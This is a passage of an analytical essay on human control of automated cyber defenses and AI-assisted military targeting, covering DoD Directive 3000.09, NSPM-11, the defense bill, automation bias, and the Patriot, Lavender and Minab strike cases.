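| Finders | searched the code and helped build exploits | which program to audit and what to look for |
| Maintainers | helped test the fixes | how to repair PHP, whom to tell and when to release |
| Site owners | filtered requests and installed packages | whether to go offline and when to update |
| Attackers | scanned the internet and tried many variations | probably the targets and methods, though the records don't show this |

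Defenders may have been lucky as well as quick. The analyst Sanabria thought the publicly available exploits didn't work, because the flaws are hard to exploit. If so, many owners who did nothing would have been safe that week, and the shutdowns look excessive in hindsight. They were still reasonable given what owners knew at the time. The security firm Trail of Bits had built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers, and site owners couldn't know whether criminals had one too. The danger also lasted well beyond October. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) describes a related flaw that came to light in November.

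The episode doesn't fit well with the claim that evenly matched opponents give AI more autonomy. Defenders started with a lead of up to 81 days, but the leak cut it short. As the gap closed, many owners shut down their sites instead of giving AI more autonomy. Most websites can close for a day, an option the commander by the river doesn't have at the front.

### Which defenses run without approval

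At the hospital, security software flags a computer sending data to an unfamiliar address. The software could block the address, isolate the computer from the network, install a patch or strike back at the attacker's machine. Security teams commonly let software block addresses by itself, and often let it isolate ordinary laptops. They are more careful about patching important servers, and hardly any private organization strikes back.

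Reversibility explains this order better than parity, which doesn't vary because the hospital faces the same attacker whichever action it considers. A mistaken block takes seconds to lift. In July 2026, for example, Imunify360, a company that protects web servers, responded to a serious flaw in WordPress, the website software. Its staff had filtering rules running on every protected server about twelve hours after the alert, and adjusted them later the same day because of a problem with legitimate traffic. People wrote and tested the rules, and software then applied them to each request without human approval.

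How long an action takes to undo isn't enough by itself, because the harm it does in the meantime matters too. Let p be the chance that the alarm is genuine, L the damage an attacker does each minute, and d the minutes a person takes to approve a response. Let C be the cost per minute of acting by mistake, and r the minutes needed to undo it. If the person would catch every false alarm, letting the software act at once is worthwhile when

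p × L × d > (1 − p) × C × r.

Suppose half of a hospital's alarms are genuine, an attacker does $1,000 of damage a minute, approval takes ten minutes, and isolating a machine takes an hour to undo. Acting at once saves an average of $5,000 per alarm. Isolating a receptionist's laptop by mistake costs $5 a minute, so errors cost an average of $150 per alarm, and the hospital should automate. Isolating the patient-records server by mistake costs $2,000 a minute, which raises the average to $60,000, and the hospital should wait for a person.

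If a more dangerous attacker does $20,000 of damage a minute, acting at once saves $100,000, and the hospital should automate even for the records server. In this calculation, the case for automation grows with the damage the attacker can do and doesn't peak when the two sides are evenly matched. The calculation leaves out attackers who set off false alarms on purpose to make the hospital cut off its own server.

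Patches are hard to place in the order. Phones and browsers often update themselves, and WordPress has installed minor security releases automatically by default since 2013. Large organizations tend to test patches before installing them. In SafeBreach's compilation, 63 percent of critical flaws that attackers were already using remained open after a week. That figure should be much lower if most organizations let software install such fixes as soon as they came out. This is only indirect evidence about whether organizations require approval, since some flaws have no quick fix and some owners don't know that they have the software. The figure also doesn't distinguish AI from older automatic updates.

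The CrowdStrike outage shows why they hesitate. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent an automatic update to Windows computers running its software to help them detect a new attack technique. The update supplied data for 21 fields to a program built to handle 20. The program read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

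CrowdStrike could reverse its update in minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. An action can therefore look reversible but disable the machine needed to undo it. Requiring each customer's approval might not have helped, because few would have spotted the extra field. Sending the update to 1 percent of the machines first would have limited the damage to about 85,000 of them, but it would have left the rest without the new protection for about an hour. The company later adopted staged releases for these updates.

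Striking back comes last, partly because it can't always be reversed. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the hospital might disable another hospital's server and be unable to undo the harm to patients there. American law also generally forbids private organizations from breaking into an attacker's machine. Governments have more freedom, and the US directive on autonomy in weapons exempts cyber capabilities, but governments keep their practice secret.

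People automate some irreversible actions, such as firing a Phalanx gun at an incoming missile. In the terms of the hospital example, p is close to 1 and L is very large. Usually, neither justification applies to a drone choosing between a truck and an ambulance.

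## What has happened to the written rules on human control

No rule requires a person to approve every attack by the US military, though many people believe one does. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, allows weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves if they pass certain tests and reviews. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision, citing the conduct of America's competitors.

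### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's 2012 policy, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

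The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the word "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition. People can also exercise the judgment before launch. A commander who sends a drone to search one road for an hour, knowing that only enemy vehicles use it, may have exercised enough judgment, although nobody approves the strike itself. The directive therefore permits weapons that choose a particular target with no human in the loop.

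It does set other limits. A weapon has to work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If it can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. Lawyers also have to check that the weapon complies with the law of war.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must agree.

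| Example | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that attacks only targets a person has selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun defending a ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Automatic jammer used against enemy equipment | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them | Yes | Yes |
| Software that attacks computer networks | No | No |

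Robert Work's 2016 exceptions for cyber and electronic warfare closely match this table. A mistake in these areas is also less likely to kill someone directly. None of the exemptions depends on how strong the enemy is.

If the commander by the river were American, she couldn't change the setting on her drones on her own authority, because the directive forbids commanders to modify or use weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions without senior officials' approval. Once those officials had approved the drones for this kind of mission, she could let them strike without a pilot's approval. The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, so an army that is losing a war already has a legal way to avoid the review.

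A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what officials originally approved. This could become a serious burden in a war like Ukraine's, where each side adapts to the other's equipment within weeks. A drone that received substantially different recognition software every month might need two senior approvals each time.

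Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. An article in Lawfare cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. The Pentagon may have built no weapon that needed senior review, or it may have kept the results secret. There is no public evidence that the review has ever stopped a weapon.

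The directive never required human approval of each attack, so it is a poor test of whether rules requiring such approval survive competition. Competition could still weaken the directive's testing and review requirements, or lead officials to accept less human judgment as "appropriate".

The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 changed little. According to Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits. It also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the aim was to make autonomous weapons easier to put into service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave several reasons for the revision, including changes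 in the world and a routine requirement to reissue directives after a certain time. The sentence about human judgment stayed the same, even though China's armed forces had become far stronger since 2012.

### The orders of 2026

The pressure for change began before Trump's order. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on adopting AI faster. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment. However, an AI strategy memo doesn't cancel a directive, and Pentagon officials were still citing Directive 3000.09 in June.

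Hegseth also wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. For a brief period, those terms restricted autonomous weapons more strictly than the government's own policy did. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March.

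Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The memorandum says competitors use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It names no country, gives no examples, and does not mention human oversight anywhere else.

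Under the instructions for the update, the new directive should ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that AI systems respect commanders' authority. NSPM-11 also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as letting people monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A system could meet that definition with a person on the loop who approves nothing beforehand. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, so how much it loosens human control depends on rules that officials had not yet written.

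A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, and that the ally might then expel American forces, which depend on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory. On this view, a capable rival is a reason for more testing, because it will look for the faults that testing would have found.

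Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied this threat and whether its autonomous warfare group employed anyone to reduce harm to civilians. He wanted answers by June 26. He had received none when he spoke to reporters about a week after sending the letter, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". By the definitions used here, that is wrong, because the directive exists largely to govern weapons that can attack without further human input. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance.

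On June 25, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had also revised its targeting doctrine, which tells commanders how to choose and approve targets. According to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a second-hand account of that report, officials approved the new text in April without announcing it and have not released it. Commanders previously approved each strike in advance. Under the new text, they would supervise strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, sometimes with only seconds to do so.

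If that is accurate, it matters more than anything in NSPM-11, because it moves people from in the loop to on the loop for the decision to attack. But the same account says commanders supervise AI's target recommendations, which normally have no effect until somebody accepts them. A veto matters only if the strike will otherwise go ahead. Without the doctrine's text, we can't tell whether strikes need a commander's approval or go ahead unless one vetoes them, or for which weapons. NSPM-11 can't have caused the change, since officials approved the doctrine about two months before Trump signed the memorandum.

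The next changes were organizational. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that a Hegseth memo had put uncrewed systems under a single manager. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on September 30 and that it would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct operations. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to link troops directly with companies so that drones can change quickly in response to events in battle.

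The command doesn't exist yet. Its target date is October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon wants Congress to pass legislation first. According to a November 30 memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress doesn't act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officials in charge planned to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027.

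The announcement is delegation in one of the senses used here, because it would give machines more resources and speed up their development. It doesn't expand what they may do without approval, and a drone in the new command would still be subject to Directive 3000.09. But the command could easily come into conflict with the directive if it updates targeting software every few weeks and the directive still requires senior officials to review substantial changes.

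### No sign of a new directive

No reliable source shows that the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 by September 3 or in the three months after. The 2023 version is the latest publicly known version, and nobody outside the government can say what a newer one would change.

The Pentagon announced the 2023 revision on the day it took effect, so its silence this time is some evidence that it missed the deadline. The evidence is weak, because the Pentagon apparently approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, which could change how officials apply the directive without changing its text.

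Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about an update, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He thought it would be more useful for Congress to put human decisions about force into law.

### What the Senate would write into law

On June 10, five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, which contains rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

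The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The second phrase comes from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the proposal as keeping people in authority over lethal force.

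The draft is more specific than the directive about what these phrases require. People must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The existing senior review would become law, so a defense secretary couldn't abolish it with a memo.

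Read literally, the requirement to let people intervene would rule out many ordinary guided missiles, as well as drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts their link. The Pentagon could argue that a weapon complies if its operator can intervene while the link works, but the rule would then have little force when the link fails, which is when armies most want autonomy. It could instead argue that a weapon complies if it breaks off its attack by itself when the link fails, but that would give up many of the strikes that terminal guidance makes possible.

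The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not meant to slow the military down. It would also allow a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, and it came months before Hegseth announced one. A staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that members thought warfare was changing so quickly that it needed some central direction. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the office that would have to test the weapons.

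None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's version lacked the Senate's language on a robotic command, as Federal Budget IQ noted, so the two chambers had to settle that difference. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

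The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the House and the Senate. The sections on procurement and research include autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a plan for drone-centered reconnaissance units. None of their headings mentions human judgment over the use of force, although such a rule could appear elsewhere in the bill. Until the bill becomes law, the requirement for human judgment remains a policy that the Pentagon can change.

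### Rules in China, Russia and Ukraine

American officials justify moving quickly partly by pointing to what rival countries allow. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told the journalist Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI, for example with weapons that fire automatically at movement. Those countries' published positions are much vaguer than his description, and none is as detailed as Directive 3000.09.

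In 2018, China told a UN expert group that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. Among other conditions, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside the definition. China's position therefore leaves it free to build most of what the Pentagon is considering.

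Russia has told the same UN group that people should keep control of weapons, but that each state should decide how. It argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. No known Russian rule requires a person to approve each attack, so the self-targeting Molniya drones around Zaporizhzhia aren't evidence that Russia relaxed a rule under pressure. They do support the American complaint about competitors, at least in Russia's case.

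The Ukrainian defense ministry's reported ban on fully autonomous operation is the strictest of the three rules. Ukraine has kept it while fighting a larger enemy for its survival, which suggests that such rules can survive a desperate war. But the evidence is a news report about a policy, and a ministry that depends on foreign support has good reason to make its policy sound reassuring.

America's allies use wording as loose as the Pentagon's. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These countries aren't competing with the United States for military advantage, so loose wording is not a sign of a race between equals. Governments may simply choose it when they don't know which weapons they will want.

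The UN talks have run into the same problem. The expert group meets under a treaty on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In September 2025, 42 countries told the group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. The group met again in Geneva in March 2026. Its task was to prepare the elements of a possible agreement for a review conference that November. Even if it succeeded, governments would still have had to negotiate and ratify a treaty. It is unclear whether the conference agreed to open negotiations, but no treaty in force requires human control of autonomous weapons.

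### What drove the American changes

Rivalry played a part. NSPM-11 cites competitors' conduct, and Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any discussion of the policy has to include "what the adversaries are doing". Hegseth presented the new command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting, and drew lessons for it from Ukraine.

The case for parity is much weaker. The stated goal of NSPM-11 is "overmatch", the military term for clear superiority, and a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", including those far weaker than the United States. Hegseth named the project to set up the command after the Battle of Agincourt, where an English army beat a larger French one in 1415 with the help of the longbow. He used this story of a weaker side overcoming a stronger one with new technology to argue that cheap drones can defeat expensive weapons.

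A supporter of the parity claim could reply that officials rarely admit to being level with a rival. A country whose lead is shrinking would also talk about preserving its superiority, and the parity claim predicts that a country worried about losing its lead will loosen its rules. This reply is fair, but it needs evidence that the rules loosened as the gap closed. NSPM-11 contains no estimate of the gap. The timing doesn't provide that evidence either, because the one known revision since 2012 was partly routine, and the 2026 orders came from an administration that wanted faster adoption in all areas.

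Several other motives had nothing to do with the balance of power. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single suppliers. After the quarrel with Anthropic, NSPM-11 directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system the military relies on. The United States was also using AI to find targets in its war with Iran, a far weaker opponent. That war had included the mistaken strike on a girls' school in Minab. An administration with these concerns might have rewritten the directive even if China had made no advances.

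Domestic politics also pushed toward stricter rules. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. The Senate committee was responding to the same rivals as the White House but still proposed stricter rules along with faster adoption, so rivalry evidently leaves governments some choice about how to respond.

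### Why the nuclear rule has lasted longer

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft would go further by banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. Nobody has organized comparable support for requiring a person to approve every drone strike.

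Keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch is a much smaller military disadvantage than keeping one in charge of drones. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a launch is one decision, while a drone force may require thousands in a week. A country with submarines at sea can also retaliate after losing every missile on land. Suppose 99 of every 100 warnings of an attack are real, and a person would catch the one false alarm. Launching automatically would save the land missiles in a real attack but start a nuclear war after a false alarm. It would be worthwhile only if that war were less than 99 times as bad as losing the missiles, which few leaders could believe.

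The danger is also shared, since each country wants its rival to keep control of its nuclear weapons, whatever it thinks of the rival's intentions. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, joint restraint is most plausible when the danger is shared.

Leaders also have a personal interest in keeping nuclear launch under human control. A president who automated it would give up their own authority, whereas automating drone strikes takes decisions away from captains and pilots. The exceptions, the Soviet dead hand and North Korea's 2022 law, fit this explanation because both dealt with the possibility that the leader was already dead.

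The United States and China agreed on human control while their nuclear arsenals were very unequal. In 2024, the United States had roughly 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and China had about 600, so parity explains little about the agreement.

The rule is also less secure than the Lima statement suggests. The statement isn't a treaty and includes no inspections. A month earlier, the Biden administration had published a framework under National Security Memorandum-25 that prohibited removing the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance, with little public argument. Its public text contains no replacement for the ban, though the classified annex might. Trump has not announced any plan to automate launch decisions.

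No country has had to obey the rule in a nuclear war. The rule covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and allows AI to help with much of what comes before it. The Senate committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, and the Lima statement doesn't mention the warning systems that would alert a president to an attack. A president could therefore keep sole authority to launch and still have to decide within minutes, using a warning and a list of targets that AI had produced.

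## Whether a person who approves still decides

An army can obey a rule that a person must approve every strike while giving that person too little time, information or authority to refuse. The approval then becomes nominal, but outsiders can't easily see the change because an officer's name still goes on every strike.

### How approval becomes nominal

Suppose an army keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, and nobody may strike a target until one of them approves it. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day, which gives them 14.4 minutes per target if software recommends 1,000 targets a day, but only 86 seconds if better software recommends 10,000.

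The table below assumes that 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong ones when they have 14 minutes but only 20 percent when they have 86 seconds.

| Targets a day | Time for each | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds | 500 | 100 | 400 |

Ten times as many targets lead to forty times as many mistaken strikes. The catch rates are guesses, but mistaken strikes will grow faster than targets whenever hurried reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. The army could prevent this by putting 100 reviewers on duty, but it may not want to if it bought the software to save staff.

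The faster pace is realistic. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. She also reported that about 20 people using its software could match the targeting staff of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 72 seconds for each.

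More time helps reviewers catch errors caused by outdated records only if they can check a source the software didn't use. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the slower case come from outdated records, and the other 10 come from the software misreading the records. Reviewers who check each recommendation against the same records can catch at most the 10 misreadings, however much time they have.

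A reviewer may also get into trouble for saying no. Suppose refusing a real target brings her 1 unit of trouble with her superiors, and approving a false one brings her 10. If she cares only about staying out of trouble, she should refuse whenever she thinks the chance that the target is false is above 1 in 11. But her superiors notice a delay immediately and may never learn who was in a destroyed building. If only one wrong approval in ten comes to light, she should refuse only when she thinks the target is more likely to be false than real.

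Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, quoted by Schogol, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. In the faster case above, AI only supports the kill chain, because people approve every strike, but those people let through four out of five mistakes.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, students using the aid missed the problem 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without one. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it 65 percent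 of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the problem in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, which the researchers sometimes described as highly competent, and could change their answers.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then leveled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. A short introduction to AI could make reviewers more trusting than no training at all, though a comparison between different people can't prove that training has this effect.

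Other experiments have found ways to reduce the bias. Skitka and her colleagues later found that people made fewer such errors when they expected to be held accountable for their accuracy. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and co-authors made people think before relying on AI, for example by having them answer before seeing its advice. This reduced overreliance more than showing them the AI's explanations did, but participants liked these designs least. An army under time pressure would probably dislike them too, because they slow decisions down.

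The newest evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias. These are the first direct experimental results on automation bias in a military population. But the paper notes that some risks come from senior commanders' decisions rather than operators' bias. Cadets who judge AI well may still be assigned to jobs that allow 86 seconds per target.

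### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Official inquiries established the main facts, so these shootdowns are the best documented of the three cases examined here.

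The Patriot's computer labeled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery was missing much of its communications equipment, so its crew had little independent information about what was in the air. They had the authority to refuse but only about a minute to decide, and they fired. A British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed.

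The second case is a weaker example of nominal approval, because nobody had meant to approve a shot. Patriot crews can let the system fire by itself, and according to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, this battery was in automatic mode when an officer ordered its launchers made ready.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews operated the Patriot missile system largely automatically and had learned in training to trust its software. The task force thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack. But Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles in a campaign in which friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

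Suppose the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false. Trusting the computer was therefore much riskier against Iraq than against the stronger enemy the army had prepared for.

### Lavender

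In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, often checking only that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

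If all this is true, the approval was nominal. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex would catch few of those errors, because it couldn't distinguish a militant from another man with the same name.

The Israeli military acknowledges having such a database but says it only helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It denies using AI to identify militants and says analysts must examine each target independently. So the system's existence is established, but the 20 seconds, the error rate and the number of people marked remain allegations. The accounts of six people with direct experience are substantial evidence, but they may describe what some units did in the first weeks of the war, not a rule that applied throughout it.

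### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission said the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians as of June and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

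The error began with people, though AI probably contributed to it. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's finding that an analyst had noticed the changes by 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as military.

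Bloomberg's sources also said that the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir, included the site in its recommendations for the first day of the war. They said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted those recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) points out that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Erfan's headline is therefore an overstatement.

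The account of Maven's role comes from unnamed people describing a Pentagon inquiry that the public hasn't seen. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Early reports also blamed Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

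In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. This fits Bloomberg's account better than it first appears, because people failed to correct the record, Maven passed the mistake on, and other people accepted it. Semafor adds that reviewers who didn't compare new satellite photos with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Even a brief look at a recent photo might have saved the school, though more time with the outdated record probably would not have.

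Staff cuts made that less likely. According to Erfan, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. One specialist working 24 hours without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. Hegseth had ordered these cuts; software didn't impose them.

More AI could also help prevent such mistakes. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions for rechecking intelligence and flagging inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person.

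Suppose such software flagged 200 of 10,000 targets. The ten reviewers could then spend an hour on each of those and still have about 15 seconds for each of the rest. This would be a great improvement if the software caught nearly all the mistakes, but a person's approval of the other 9,800 targets would mean even less than before.

### Fast approval against weaker enemies

The wars in Gaza and Iran suggest that human approval can become a formality even when the opponent is much weaker. Israel was far stronger than Hamas, and the United States and Israel were far stronger than Iran. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month.

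The monthly figure averages about 430 targets a day, which would let ten reviewers spend 33 minutes on each target. But the number of reviewers isn't public, and planners may have approved many of the first day's targets long before the war. The strike totals therefore show how fast the campaign was, but not how much thought went into each target.

A military that is much stronger than its opponent may be more likely to approve strikes with little scrutiny. An air force that controls the sky can attack almost as many targets as its staff can find, and Israel's air force ran out of targets in earlier Gaza wars. Against an equal rival, air defenses and lost aircraft would limit the number of strikes, so each reviewer might have fewer targets to check. But reviewers would probably also have less time to check urgent targets, such as a missile launcher about to fire.

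On September 16, 2026, a few days before Bloomberg published its investigation, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the witnesses' warning still needs checking against official records of how reviewers worked.

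One of the witnesses, the former State Department official Steven Feldstein, told O'Connor in November that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he was right, the pressure for speed came partly from a mistaken belief about how to win. The military benefit is also uncertain, since Iran was still attacking American forces nearly nine months after the war began. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that Maven made individual strikes less accurate, because an army that finds more targets may carry out more strikes.

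A defender of the parity claim can reply, with some justification, that the United States built these systems with equal rivals in mind and then used them on whoever it was fighting. The 2017 memo that created Project Maven referred to keeping an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". In April 2026, Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI and gave targeting cycles as an example (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). The Patriot crews had similarly brought habits suited to a heavy missile attack into a war with few missiles.

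But Maven's first job under the same 2017 memo was in the campaign against Islamic State, which was not an evenly matched opponent. The reply also doesn't apply to Lavender, which Israel used to identify members of Hamas and a smaller armed group. More importantly, preparing for a strong rival explains why an army owns fast software, but commanders still choose how fast to use it. The compound at Minab couldn't move, although people and equipment inside it could. Central Command could have checked a recent photo and attacked a day later at little risk to its forces.

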